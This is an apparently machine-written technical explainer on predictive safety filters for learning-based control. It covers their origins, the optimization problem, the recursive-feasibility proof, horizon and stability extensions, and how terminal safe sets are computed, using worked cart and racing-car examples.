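# Model predictive safety filters and predictive safety certification

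## What a predictive safety filter is and where it came from

A predictive safety filter is an algorithm that sits between a controller and a physical machine and changes the controller's commands only when they would leave the machine unable to stay safe. Its inventors designed it mainly for learned controllers, which often perform well but seldom come with a proof that they will stay within safety limits. Many times a second, the filter looks for a short sequence of commands that could follow the proposed one and bring the machine into a condition that engineers already know to be safe. If it finds one, it lets the proposed command through.

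Suppose a car's driving policy, learned by trial and error, calls for more throttle on the straight before a bend. Although the car will still be on the road a tenth of a second from now, the filter must determine within milliseconds whether the brakes could still slow it in time if the throttle opened now. If they could, the filter allows the policy's command. Otherwise, it applies the closest command that still leaves room to brake.

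### States, constraints and safety over all time

Control engineers describe such a machine by its state x, a list of numbers that gives its condition at one moment. For the car, these are position, speed and heading. The input u is whatever the controller can set, here the steering angle and the throttle or brake. Time runs in steps k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a dynamics model, x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k)), predicts the next state from the current state and input. The constraints require the state to stay in a permitted set X (the car on the track) and the input to stay in a permitted set U (braking within the brakes' maximum force).

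In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts its policy, the rule that maps states to actions, to collect more reward over time. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) point out in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* that most popular reinforcement learning algorithms do not explicitly account for constraints. An agent may therefore discover that an action is dangerous only by taking it.

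In this literature, a system is safe if its state x(k) lies in X and its input u(k) lies in U at every future step. When the model is uncertain, Wabersich and Zeilinger require that, with at least a chosen probability, no constraint is violated at any step of the run. This is stricter than what many safe reinforcement learning methods require, some of which only satisfy the constraints on average.

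Checking that the next state obeys the constraints is not enough to guarantee safety in this sense. *Data-Driven Safety Filters*, a tutorial by Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues, gives the example of a car whose steering angle fails to match the road's curvature for a fraction of a second. The car does not leave the track immediately, but it may reach a state from which it cannot avoid leaving.

This can happen quickly. In a hypothetical example, the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and is 50 metres from a bend that it can take at no more than 15 metres per second. Full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, and full throttle speeds it up by 3. The car receives a new command every tenth of a second, and the policy calls for full throttle each time.

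| Moment | Distance to the bend | Speed | Distance needed to brake to 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 50.0 m | 30.0 m/s | 42.2 m |
| After one step of full throttle | 47.0 m | 30.3 m/s | 43.3 m |
| After two steps of full throttle | 43.9 m | 30.6 m/s | 44.5 m |

None of these states breaks a constraint, since the speed limit applies only inside the bend. From the last one, though, even full braking brings the car into the bend at about 15.3 metres per second. A test of the next state alone would pass both throttle commands and first detect a violation at the edge of the bend, too late to prevent it. A filter that looks ahead would pass the first command and cut the second to an acceleration of about 1.65 metres per second squared, the most that still lets the car brake in time. It would then have to brake fully, so a filter can keep a car safe and still make the ride uncomfortable.

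A set of states is invariant under a given controller if the system never leaves it once inside, and control invariant if some admissible controller can keep the system inside. The largest control invariant set within the constraints contains every state from which the system can satisfy the constraints forever under some permitted sequence of inputs. If engineers could write this set down, a filter would only need to block inputs that lead out of it. They usually cannot do so for a machine with many state variables, so predictive safety filters use planning instead.

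### From predictive control to a filter

Model predictive control (MPC) controls a system by planning repeatedly. At every step, a computer takes the measured state and uses the dynamics model to search for the sequence of inputs over the next N steps, called the horizon, that minimizes an objective such as lap time or energy use while keeping the predicted states within the constraints. It applies the first input, discards the rest and plans again from the resulting state. Replanning lets the controller correct for errors in earlier predictions.

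A predictive safety filter keeps the constrained optimization of model predictive control but changes the objective function. Each plan must end in a terminal safe set, S_f, in which a known controller can keep the system within its constraints forever. Among the plans that do, the filter picks the one whose first input is closest to u_L, the input the agent proposed. If one of these plans starts with u_L, the filter passes u_L on unchanged. The objective does not include lap time or comfort, which are left to the agent. For the car, S_f could be all states in which it is in its lane at 15 metres per second or less, because an ordinary lane-keeping controller can keep it there indefinitely, and the backup plan is to brake.

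In ordinary MPC the designer wants the real trajectory to follow the predicted one, whereas the filter's backup plan is there in case the agent's next command fails the test. While the agent's commands keep passing, the car goes down the straight at 30 metres per second and the filter computes a new braking plan ten times a second, but the car never carries one out in full. The car can therefore spend most of its time well outside S_f, as long as it can get back there within the horizon.

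Separating safety from performance makes the filter easier to design than a good controller, because, Wabersich and Zeilinger argue, keeping a system safe is generally simpler than finding the best policy under constraints. For example, a plan that only brakes in lane can protect a policy that races. The separation also allows more freedom in choosing the agent's objective. Its reward may be discontinuous or measurable only by experiment, and an engineer may even want to feed the machine test signals just to gather data. However, once a filter edits the agent's commands, it becomes hard to prove anything about how well the agent performs.

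The agent interacts with the filter and the machine as one system. When the agent proposes u_L in state x, the filter applies the input π_S(x, u_L), so the agent faces the dynamics f(x, π_S(x, u_L)) and may propose any input. Wabersich and Zeilinger call this a "safe system", to which one can attach any reinforcement learning algorithm unchanged. A person can also take the agent's place, and Wabersich and Zeilinger compare the filter to a driver assistance system that can overrule a student driver when safety requires it.

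"As little as necessary" refers only to the present step, so it is weaker than it sounds. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues define an ideal filter as one that minimizes the total change to the commands over all future time. Such a filter is rarely practical, mostly because nobody knows in advance what a learning agent or a human will ask for. They approximated it in a simulation of an inverted pendulum, a rod that a weak motor must keep near upright. For six seconds the proposed torque alternated between full power in each direction, a signal meant to break the limits. The near-ideal filter, which was given the whole signal beforehand, overrode it for the first 1.8 seconds and did not need to change it again during the run. A predictive safety filter with a 20-step horizon, which was not given the signal in advance, also kept the pendulum safe but changed the commands far more in total.

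### The line of descent

The idea of letting an untrusted controller run under the guard of a trusted one predates its use with machine learning. In the mid-1990s, the concern was that software upgrades could bring down a working system. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory that never installed a proven process improvement because the last change to the control code had shut down the whole line. The standard safeguard of the time, running copies on several computers and taking a majority vote, did not help because upgrading a minority of the copies had no effect, however good the upgrade, and a faulty upgrade to the majority brought the system down.

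The Simplex architecture permits components that behave differently so long as each meets the same requirements. It sorts the states of the plant into operational states, mishap states that involve damage or injury, and hazardous states in between. A decision module switches to a trusted baseline controller when the new controller may take the plant out of the safe region. In *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*, Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) worked out the control side and demonstrated it on a vapour deposition system of the kind that semiconductor makers use. Simplex resembles a predictive safety filter, but it switches between two controllers, and in its traditional form the baseline keeps control after a switch. A predictive filter can correct one command slightly and pass the next one unchanged.

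Jeremy Gillula and Claire Tomlin brought the arrangement to reinforcement learning. Wabersich and Zeilinger trace the notion of a "safety framework" to a 2011 paper by Gillula and Tomlin, in which a model-based computation yields a safe set of states and a safe policy that may override the learner to keep the state inside the set. In *Guaranteeing safe online machine learning via reachability analysis*, Gillula (2013) describes wrapping the learner's outputs in a second controller that guards against the worst possible disturbance. In one of his tests, a quadrotor helicopter kept a moving ground vehicle in view while learning how the vehicle moved.

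The scheme also worked for learning on real hardware. In *Reducing Conservativeness in Safety Guarantees by Learning Disturbances Online*, Gillula and Tomlin (2012) had a quadrotor learn to control its own altitude. The learned controller outperformed their hand-tuned one while the system stayed safe. The scheme's weak point was computing the safe set through reachability analysis, which requires far more computation as the number of state variables grows.

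Meanwhile, Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues at Berkeley were adding learning to MPC. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (2011) describes a controller that evaluates every candidate input sequence with two models. It computes the cost with a learned model, updated as data arrives, and checks the constraints with a fixed linear model whose error has a known bound. A bad learned model can therefore worsen performance without endangering safety, and the safety proof holds whatever the cost function contains. This is very nearly the filter's separation of safety from performance, but the MPC itself has to be the controller, so the scheme cannot be used with a policy from another learning method.

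Researchers from the two lines had already collaborated. Melanie Zeilinger worked with Gillula and Tomlin on *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2014), and in 2018 she and Kim Wabersich, both at ETH Zurich, added predictive planning to the safety framework. Their paper, *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, treated linear systems with a bounded disturbance. At each step, their scheme tests whether the proposed input leads to a state from which a feasible trajectory reaches a known safe set. If the planning problem has no solution at a later step, the system can follow the most recent feasible plan.

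The full safe set consists of the known safe set plus every state from which the planner can reach the known set, so nobody has to compute the full set beforehand. The planner can enlarge a small, cautious safe set obtained by any other method. The paper notes in passing that the result could be seen as a "safety filter".

Wabersich and Zeilinger adopted that name in a later paper from the same year, on nonlinear systems. They extended the scheme to models estimated from data and tested it on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. They report that the agent learned to do this after eight episodes, about 30 seconds of motion, without violating the constraints, and that the filter intervened less often as the model improved. The same learning policy without the filter violated the constraints. One simulated pendulum is weak evidence for a general method,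 but the test did show that an agent which did not account for constraints could learn a task close to a constraint limit.

"Model predictive safety certification" and "predictive safety filter" are two names for the same idea. Other researchers developed closely related methods under different names. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues list active set methods, predictive shielding and SHERPA (the Safety Handling Exploration with Risk Perception Algorithm) as methods that also compute backup plans just in time. They use "safety filter" more broadly, for any module that minimally modifies a desired input to keep a system safe. This includes filters built on reachability or on control barrier functions, which define a safe set with a formula instead of a plan.

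### What any guarantee rests on

If the system starts in a state from which a backup plan exists, whether the filter keeps it safe depends on the dynamics model, the state measurement, the terminal safe set and the solver. The car from the table shows how easily each of these can fail. After its first step of throttle, it is 47.0 metres from the bend and travelling at 30.3 metres per second. The filter calculates that it needs 43.3 metres to brake, which leaves a margin of 3.7 metres.

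If the road is wet and the brakes deliver 7 metres per second squared where the model has 8, the car needs 49.5 metres to stop, and the filter has approved a state from which it cannot stop in time. Wabersich, Taylor and colleagues count deriving and verifying an accurate model among the most time-consuming parts of designing a safety-critical controller. Even with a perfect model, the filter can fail if the state is measured wrongly. If the car's true speed is 31.3 metres per second but the sensor reads 30.3, the car needs 47.2 metres to stop and has 47.0. The basic theory does not cover this problem, since the tutorial assumes direct measurements of the state, and Wabersich and Zeilinger assume for their linear scheme that the state is fully observable.

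An error in the terminal safe set is harder to notice. If gravel lowers the safe speed on the bend to 14 metres per second but the set still allows 15, a plan that ends at 15 satisfies every constraint in the optimization, yet the car runs off the road.

Finally, the solver must finish in time, because the machine typically holds the previous input while the solver runs. In this example, if the solution is one step late, the car stays at full throttle and a tenth of a second later is in the state shown in the last row of the table.

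## The optimization problem and the proof that it stays solvable

Given the measured state x(k) and the proposed input u_L, the filter solves an optimization problem over the inputs u_0, …, u_(N−1) of an N-step plan. Engineers call the basic version the nominal problem because it treats the model as exact. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) gives this problem in six lines, reproduced here in slightly different notation:

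| Line of the problem | Meaning |
|---|---|
| minimize ‖u_L − u_0‖ | The plan's first input is as close as possible to the proposed input. |
| x_0 = x(k) | The plan starts from the measured state. |
| x_(i+1) = f(x_i, u_i) for i = 0, …, N−1 | Each planned state follows from the one before according to the model. |
| x_i in X for i = 0, …, N−1 | Every planned state satisfies the state constraints. |
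| u_i in U for i = 0, …, N−1 | Every planned input satisfies the input constraints. |
| x_N in S_f | The plan ends in the terminal safe set. |

The filter applies u_0. The other inputs appear only in the constraints, so all feasible plans that share the best first input are equally optimal. If the machine has more than one input, the designer must also decide what "close" means. For example, a car's filter may have to choose between a small change in steering and a larger change in braking. Designers usually settle this by giving each input a weight.

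If the minimum is zero, then u_0 equals u_L, and the solver has found a plan that starts with the agent's own command, respects every constraint and ends in S_f. As Didier and Zeilinger (2024) note in *Approximate predictive control barrier function for discrete-time systems*, the minimum is also zero whenever such a plan exists, because a distance cannot be negative.

This certificate covers a single command, and only if the filter stays on. Wabersich and Zeilinger define an input as certified if the filter passes it unchanged and continued use of the filter keeps the system safe. The agent's policy may still be dangerous, and its next command may fail the test. A minimum above zero shows only that no N-step plan starts with u_L, though a longer one might.

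### How the horizon changes the answer

For example, a cart on a straight track has position p and velocity v, which follow p(k+1) = p(k) + v(k) and v(k+1) = v(k) + u(k), where u is the input and k is the time step. The input must lie between −1 and 1, and a wall limits the position to p ≤ 10. The terminal safe set contains every state with v = 0 and p ≤ 10, and the terminal controller applies u = 0, which keeps a stationary cart where it is. The cart is now at (p, v) = (5, 2), and the agent proposes u = +1.

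With N = 1 the problem has no solution, because one step of full braking only reduces the velocity to 1. With N = 2 the only way to stop in time is to brake fully twice, which takes the cart through (7, 1) to (8, 0). The filter therefore applies −1, the opposite of what the agent proposed. With N = 3 the cart can coast for one step and then brake twice, through (7, 2) and (9, 1) to (10, 0), so the filter applies 0.

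The two-step filter would also have overruled an agent that proposed 0, although the three-step plan proves that 0 is safe. An N-step problem tests whether the next state can reach S_f in the remaining N − 1 steps. From (7, 2) the cart needs two steps to stop, but a two-step filter has only one left.

Adding a fourth step to the horizon would not let the filter accept a larger input here. If it accepted a small positive input e, the velocity would be 2 + e, and even with full braking from then on, the cart would be at 10 + 2e three steps from now, beyond the wall. A fourth step would come too late to prevent this. Once the horizon is long enough for the cart to stop, the wall's position determines which inputs are safe.

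Lengthening the horizon never rules out a plan, since the terminal controller can extend any N-step plan by one more input. At higher speeds, the fourth step matters because a cart at (0, 4) needs four steps to stop, ending exactly at the wall. The problem therefore has a solution with N = 4 but none with N = 3. A larger terminal set can have the same effect as a longer horizon.

If the filter applies 0, the cart is at (7, 2) one step later. Its position two steps after that will be 11 + u_0, so the filter must apply −1, whatever the agent proposes and however long the horizon is. The longer horizon gave the agent more freedom at the first step, so the filter had to brake harder at the second.

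### Why a solution now means a solution later

Each solution guarantees that the constraints hold at the current step. For safety over all time, the problem must also have a solution at every later step. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility, and they prove it by constructing a valid plan for the next step from the current plan.

The proof requires the terminal set S_f to lie inside X, the terminal controller κ_f to use only inputs in U, and S_f to be invariant under κ_f, meaning that a system in S_f is still in S_f one step later. The cart's terminal set meets all three requirements.

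Suppose the problem has a solution at time k, with inputs u_0, …, u_(N−1) and states x_0, …, x_N. The filter applies u_0, and the machine moves to x(k+1) = f(x(k), u_0), which is the planned state x_1. For the next problem, drop u_0 from the plan and append the terminal controller's input at the end. This gives the candidate plan u_1, …, u_(N−1), κ_f(x_N), which satisfies each constraint:

- It starts from x_1, which is the new measured state.
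- Its states obey the model. They are x_1, …, x_N, followed by the new final state f(x_N, κ_f(x_N)).
- The states x_1, …, x_(N−1) satisfied the state constraints in the old plan, and x_N satisfies them because S_f lies inside X.
- The inputs u_1, …, u_(N−1) satisfied the input constraints in the old plan, and κ_f(x_N) is in U.
- The new final state is in S_f, because x_N was in S_f and the set is invariant.

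So the problem has a solution at time k+1, and the same argument covers k+2 and all later steps. For the cart, the plan 0, −1, −1 from (5, 2) becomes the plan −1, −1, 0 from (7, 2), and its last step keeps the cart at rest against the wall. The filter does not have to follow the shifted plan, because the solver may find one whose first input is closer to the agent's next command.

The feasible set, which contains every state from which the problem has a solution, is therefore invariant under the filter. Wabersich and Zeilinger call it an implicitly defined safe set because it is defined only through the optimization problem. The proof requires the problem to have a solution at the first step. The problem has no solution for the cart at (5, 2) with N = 1, so the result does not apply.

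The proof uses the terminal set's invariance only for the appended step, but it fails without it. The linear scheme that Wabersich and Zeilinger published in 2018 also accepted terminal sets that are safe but not invariant for the plan. With such a set, the problem can become infeasible, so the scheme keeps its last feasible plan as a backup.

The proof equates the real next state x(k+1) with the planned state x_1, which requires an exact model and an exact state measurement. Suppose the cart coasts from (5, 2) on a slight slope that the model leaves out, and arrives at (7, 2.1). Even with full braking, it will be at 10.2 two steps later, so no feasible plan of any length exists. The velocity error was only 0.1, but the original plan had left no margin for it.

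A sensor error can be harder to notice. If the position sensor always reads 0.1 too low, it reads 5.0 when the cart is at 5.1. The filter then computes the same plans as before and finds a solution at every step, but the cart stops at 10.1, beyond the limit.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's nominal filter for reinforcement learning slightly relaxes the assumption that the model is exact. The model must be exact only on a known set of states and inputs, and an additional constraint keeps every plan within that set.

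### The smallest change now and the smallest change over time

The proof does not depend on the proposed input or the objective. *Predictive safety filter using system level synthesis* (2022) makes the same point about a filter for systems with disturbances, where recursive feasibility is completely independent of the cost function. A designer can therefore replace the objective and keep the guarantee.

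Suppose the cart's agent proposes +1 at every step. The table gives the state and applied input under the filter with N = 2, the filter with any longer horizon, and steady braking at −0.5, which also respects every constraint.

| Step | N = 2 | N = 3 or more | Steady braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 2), −1 | (5, 2), 0 | (5, 2), −0.5 |
| 1 | (7, 1), 0 | (7, 2), −1 | (7, 1.5), −0.5 |
| 2 | (8, 1), 0 | (9, 1), −1 | (8.5, 1), −0.5 |
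| 3 | (9, 1), −1 | (10, 0), 0 | (9.5, 0.5), −0.5 |
| State after step 3 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Sum of squared corrections | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Largest correction | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |

The longer horizon makes the first correction smaller but leaves the total unchanged. Steady braking has a lower total and a lower peak, although its first correction is larger than the three-step filter's. The standard objective counts only the first correction, so it cannot favour steady braking.

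The difference can be much larger. Autenrieb, Spiller and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go*, simulated a quadrotor flying past two spherical obstacles from 100 starting conditions and added up the squared corrections over 90 steps. A filter that minimized only the current correction had an average total of 200.5. One that minimized the sum over a 15-step prediction averaged 83.8, but took about 25 milliseconds per step instead of 0.3. Their own filter uses a neural network to estimate the cost of future corrections, and averaged 101.3 at 3.3 milliseconds per step.

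All these filters enforced the same safety constraints, which came from a control barrier function rather than a terminal set, so the differences come from how each filter chose among safe inputs. However, the comparison favours filters that look ahead, because the controller being filtered was a fixed rule that the designers knew, unlike a learning agent or a human driver.

*Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2023) had already presented a filter that accounts for the agent's future commands. At each step, the method simulates the agent on the model to predict its commands for the next M steps. The objective is a weighted sum of the differences between those commands and the first M inputs of the plan. With M = 1, this is the standard filter. For the cart at (5, 2), with four steps and equal weights, the objective selects the plan that brakes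 steadily at −0.5. The method needs access to the agent's policy, so it does not suit a human operator.

In simulations of a cart balancing a pole, the new objective reduced the total size of the corrections by up to 25 percent and the largest correction by up to 52 percent. With M = 10, each problem took about 60 percent longer to solve. The filter also intervened more often. In flights with a small drone, the overall size of the corrections fell from 2.96 to 2.03 with M = 10, while the average number of corrected steps rose from 76 to 194 out of 497. A designer who cares more about the size of the corrections than their number would count this as less intervention.

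Penalizing changes in the input is a simpler remedy. Tearle, Wabersich and colleagues (2021), in *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control*, added a term that grows with the difference between successive inputs. They wanted to prevent chattering, in which the input switches rapidly between the agent's command and the filter's correction near a limit. *Chronos and CRS* (2022), which describes a miniature racing car and its software, uses the same term. Its objective is

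‖u_0 − u_L‖² + ‖u_0 − u(k−1)‖² + ‖u_1 − u_0‖² + … + ‖u_(N−1) − u_(N−2)‖²,

with a weight on the first term and another on the rest.

With this penalty, the filter also changes safe commands. Suppose the last input was 0 and the agent proposes 1, which is safe. If the weights are equal and the plan can hold its input constant, the best first input is 0.5. In drone flights by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a standard filter corrected an average of 299 of the 497 steps with the penalty and 76 without it. They consider the penalty unsuitable for most safety filters, though it made sense in racing, where the car needed smooth inputs. The penalty also removes the simple test for whether a command is certified, because a safe command can have an objective value above zero.

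### Adding a guarantee of convergence

None of these objectives makes the machine accomplish anything. If the cart's agent keeps proposing +1, the filter replaces each command with 0 and the cart stays against the wall forever, even though every constraint holds and the problem always has a solution. In *Predictive stability filters for nonlinear dynamical systems affected by disturbances*, Didier, Zanelli and colleagues (2024) warn that common safety filters can cause a system to settle at such unintended rest points or to oscillate. In their example, a driver's delayed reactions make a car weave within its lane, and a filter that only prevents crashes would allow this.

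Ordinary MPC can avoid this because its objective measures the distance from a target. With a suitable objective, the value of the best plan falls at every step until the system reaches the target. This makes the value a Lyapunov function, whose decrease along every trajectory proves convergence. A filter's objective instead measures the distance from the agent's command, which may steer the system anywhere.

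Milios, Wabersich and colleagues (2024), in *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters*, keep the filter's objective and add the MPC cost as a constraint. They give each plan a stability cost

J = ℓ(x_0, u_0) + … + ℓ(x_(N−1), u_(N−1)) + V_f(x_N),

where the stage cost ℓ grows with the distance from the target and V_f estimates the cost beyond the end of the plan. The filter may choose only plans with J ≤ J_B(k), a budget that it updates at every step. If the plan chosen at time k had stability cost V(k), the next budget can be

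J_B(k+1) = V(k) − ζ ℓ(x(k), u(k)),

where ζ is a number between a small positive minimum and 1.

The shifted plan from the earlier proof shows that the filter can always meet this budget. Dropping the first input removes ℓ(x(k), u(k)) from the cost. Appending the terminal controller's input adds one stage cost at the end, but the designer chooses V_f to fall by at least that amount. The shifted plan therefore costs at most V(k) − ℓ(x(k), u(k)), which is within the budget because ζ is at most 1. Each step uses up at least ζ times the stage cost from a finite total, so the stage cost must shrink to zero and the state converges to the target.

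Suppose a plan has a cost of 100, of which the present step accounts for 10. The shifted plan then has a cost of at most 90. With ζ = 1, the next plan's cost may be no more than 90, while with ζ = 0.1 it may be up to 99, which gives the filter more freedom to follow the agent.

Milios and colleagues prove two levels of stability. In the first, which they call bounded convergence, the system stays near the target if it starts close enough, and it eventually converges. It may still reach the target and leave again before converging, because a plan can reserve part of its budget for a later excursion. The second, uniform asymptotic stability, rules this out by tying the budget to the current state at every step, so a system that reaches the target must stay there.

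Only some of the plans that would pass the ordinary filter also meet the budget, so the filter will now change some safe commands. How many depends largely on ζ and the initial budget, which the designer can set to γ times the lowest possible stability cost, with γ at least 1. With γ = 1, the first plan must minimize that cost, so if only one plan does, the agent has no influence on the first input. A larger γ or a smaller ζ gives the agent more freedom but slows convergence. The total stage cost is guaranteed not to exceed V(0) divided by the smallest permitted ζ, so a minimum of 0.1 allows up to ten times the cost of the initial plan.

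The conflict is greatest for an agent meant to explore, because a system that must converge cannot keep visiting distant states to gather data. Milios and colleagues therefore suggest that constraint satisfaction alone may be enough for data collection, and that bounded convergence suits repeated trials in which the machine should return to a starting point between runs.

Didier and colleagues' method also requires the stability cost to fall. A tuning parameter adjusts this requirement, from strict stability at one end to the ordinary filter at the other. The method tolerates bounded disturbances by planning with stricter constraints, and its proof needs only a feasible plan, which helps when the solver has no time to find the best one. Milios and colleagues argue that this design departs from most of the MPC literature, which makes it harder to extend to moving targets. Their own version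 can follow a reference trajectory.

They tested the filter on a simulated car making two lane changes, with a horizon of 30 steps of 0.02 seconds each, and let the optimization choose ζ between 0.1 and 1. For the first five seconds, ζ averaged 0.18 and the filter passed the simulated driver's steering commands unchanged, including some very harsh ones. After that, the driver's commands would have made the car unstable, so the filter intervened and ζ stayed at 0.1. The test used a linearized model of the car. It compared the filtered drive only with the driver's unfiltered commands, so it does not show how many of the corrections an ordinary safety filter would also have made.

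## Terminal safe sets and how to compute or enlarge them

A designer can give the agent more freedom by lengthening the horizon or enlarging the terminal safe set. Memory and processing time usually limit the horizon, as *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* points out, so the terminal set often determines how much the filter restricts the agent. For example, the car from the first section can slow by 0.8 metres per second in each step of a tenth of a second. From 30 metres per second, it needs 38 steps to stop but only 19 to slow to 15 metres per second. The horizon would therefore have to be twice as long if the terminal set contained only stationary cars than if it also allowed speeds up to 15 metres per second.

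### Trading horizon for terminal set

The cart's terminal set has so far contained only states at rest. The largest usable set contains every state from which full braking stops the cart before the wall. From a whole-number speed v, the cart travels another v + (v−1) + … + 1 = v(v+1)/2 under full braking, so the condition is p ≤ 10 − v(v+1)/2. At speeds of 1, 2, 3 and 4, the maximum positions are 9, 7, 4 and 0, respectively.

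With this set in place of the resting states, the filter needs to plan only one step. From (5, 2), an input of 0 takes the cart to (7, 2), on the edge of the set, and any larger input takes it outside, so the filter applies 0. From (7, 2) it applies −1. Both inputs are the same as those it applied with N = 3 and the resting states.

The two designs agree because a filter with horizon N and terminal set K_M(S) accepts exactly the same inputs as one with horizon N + M and terminal set S. Here K_M(S) is the M-step controllable set, which Rosolia and Borrelli (2016), in *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks. A Data-Driven Control Framework*, define as the states from which a system can reach a set S in M steps without violating a constraint. Both filters require that the state after the first input can reach S in N + M − 1 further steps. If some controller can keep the system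 in S, then K_M(S) is also a valid terminal set, since the system can go to S and stay there.

Each step of this calculation therefore replaces one step of planning. The designer can do the calculation once, before the machine runs, while the filter must replan at every control step. But K_M(S) may take too much computation to find, or be too complicated to write into the optimization.

### Resting states and predecessor sets

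Resting states are the easiest terminal safe set to compute. The designer solves f(x, u) = x to find states x that a permitted input u holds in place. The set of these states is invariant, so no further computation is needed.

To find the largest set, engineers can work in the other direction, starting from the permitted set X and removing states that are bound to fail. The predecessor set Pre(C) contains every state from which some permitted input leads into C in one step. The iteration is

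C_0 = X, C_(i+1) = C_i ∩ Pre(C_i).

The iteration ends when a round removes no states. Every remaining state then has an input that keeps the system in the remaining set, so the set is control invariant. It is also the largest such set, since the iteration removes only states from which the system must eventually violate a constraint.

For the cart, X is p ≤ 10. The first round adds the condition p + v ≤ 10, because the next position is p + v whatever the input. The second adds p + 2v ≤ 11, the third p + 3v ≤ 13 and the fourth p + 4v ≤ 16. Successive boundaries meet at whole-number speeds, where they give the formula above. If the cart also has a speed limit of 4, the next condition, p + 5v ≤ 20, excludes no more states and the iteration ends. Without a speed limit, the iteration would never end.

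An unfinished result is not safe to use. After the first round, for example, the set still contains (8, 2), a state from which the cart cannot stop before the wall. A designer with limited computing time can instead work outwards from the resting states, computing K_1, K_2 and so on. Each of these sets is control invariant, so the designer can stop at any point and use the latest one.

For a linear system whose constraints are linear inequalities, every set in the iteration is a polytope, a region with flat faces. To compute a predecessor set, the computer lists the inequalities that the state and input must satisfy together, then eliminates the input. One standard method pairs each inequality that bounds the input from above with each one that bounds it from below. Twenty of each can give 400 new inequalities, and eliminating a second input could turn those into as many as 40,000. The computer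 has to find and discard the redundant ones before the next round, and even then the number of faces can grow quickly with the number of state variables.

Computation is an obstacle even for systems of moderate size. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, remark that principled methods for computing invariant sets for uncertain systems scale poorly. In their simulation with 16 state variables, they could not compute the invariant set that the 2018 linear scheme needs because the set of possible disturbances was too complex. Predecessor sets are even harder to compute for nonlinear systems, and Rosolia and Borrelli note that researchers usually settle for approximations, which are often conservative.

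### Ellipsoids from a Lyapunov inequality

An ellipsoid is much simpler to describe. Its shape takes n(n+1)/2 numbers for n state variables, which is 21 for six variables and 136 for sixteen. The designer looks for a large ellipsoid rather than the largest possible set. The ellipsoid must be invariant under a linear controller u = Kx, where x is the deviation from a resting state.

With this controller, a linear system x(k+1) = Ax(k) + Bu(k) moves to (A + BK)x. Let V(x) = xᵀPx, where P is a symmetric matrix that makes V positive everywhere except at the resting state. If

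(A + BK)ᵀP(A + BK) − P ≤ −Q

for some positive definite matrix Q, then V falls at every step by at least xᵀQx. (For matrices, "≤" means that the inequality holds whatever vector x multiplies both sides.) This is a Lyapunov inequality, and it makes every region of the form V(x) ≤ c invariant, because V starts at or below c and never rises. The designer then picks a c small enough for the whole region to respect the state limits and for Kx to respect the input limits.

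For the cart, let q be the displacement from the resting position p = 7.8. With the controller u = −0.25q − v, the function V = q² + 1.6qv + 4v² falls by 0.15q² + 3v² at each step. In the region V ≤ 3.9, the magnitude of the input stays below 0.994, within the limit of 1, and the cart never goes beyond 9.96. A few lines of algebra are therefore enough to show that the region is a valid terminal set.

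The ellipse is also much smaller than the largest safe set. It allows no speed above 1.08, whereas the largest set allows a speed of 4 at p = 0. At a speed of 1, it allows p only up to about 7.74, although the cart could still stop from p = 9. A better choice of K and P would enlarge the ellipse, but an ellipse cannot match the straight edges of the largest set, and a linear controller cannot apply full braking everywhere.

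The designer can choose K and P together by solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem whose constraints require certain matrices to have no negative eigenvalues. The substitutions E = P⁻¹ and Y = KE make all the conditions linear in the new unknowns. They are needed because K and P multiply each other in the original conditions, which makes the problem non-convex. The solver maximizes the volume of the ellipsoid, and the designer then recovers K = YE⁻¹.

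### A terminal set for a nonlinear racing car

Tearle and colleagues used this construction for a miniature racing car with strongly nonlinear tyre forces. They describe the car by five numbers: its sideways distance from the centre line, its heading relative to the track, its forward and sideways speeds, and its rate of turn. Because a racing car is meant to keep moving, they replace rest with steady driving along the centre line at constant speed. The heading, steering angle and rate of turn needed for this depend on the track's curvature, so each curvature has its own steady state.

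These steady states alone would have been a valid terminal set, but one so restrictive that the filter would have intervened too often. Tearle and colleagues therefore looked for an ellipsoid around them. They chose 21 evenly spaced curvatures, from the tightest left bend to the tightest right bend, and linearised the car's dynamics at each. They then solved a semidefinite program for a single gain K and a single matrix P that satisfy the Lyapunov inequality for all 21 linearisations. The terminal set is an ellipsoid of fixed shape, centred on the steady state for the current curvature.

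At this stage, the calculation had established invariance only for 21 linear models. The Lyapunov inequality included a margin, the matrix Q, to absorb the linearization error, but nothing yet showed that the margin was large enough. The calculation also did not cover curvatures between those of the 21 models.

Tearle and colleagues next searched for a counterexample. They scaled the ellipsoid so that it is the region V ≤ 1, then used a second optimization to maximize V at the next step over all states in the ellipsoid and all curvatures in the range, with the full nonlinear model. If the result exceeds 1, the car can leave the set, and the designer shrinks the ellipsoid and searches again. They ran the search 1,000 times from random starting points, and the result never exceeded 1.

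This is a good test, but it does not prove invariance. The function being maximized may have many local maxima, and a solver can stop at a low one. Proving invariance requires showing that the global maximum is below 1, and the searches show only that the local maxima they reached are below 1. Suppose a violating state exists and 0.3 percent of starting points lead the solver to it. Then 1,000 random starts would find it about 95 percent of the time. If only 0.01 percent of starting points lead to it, 1,000 starts would miss it about 90 percent of the time.

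The construction also leaves out changes in curvature. Tearle and colleagues model the track as segments of constant curvature, and the set is meant to be invariant within each segment. Where a straight meets a bend, the steady state jumps and the ellipsoid moves with it, so a car near the edge of the old ellipsoid may be outside the new one. Tearle and colleagues did not account for these jumps explicitly, but found that the controller handled them in practice.

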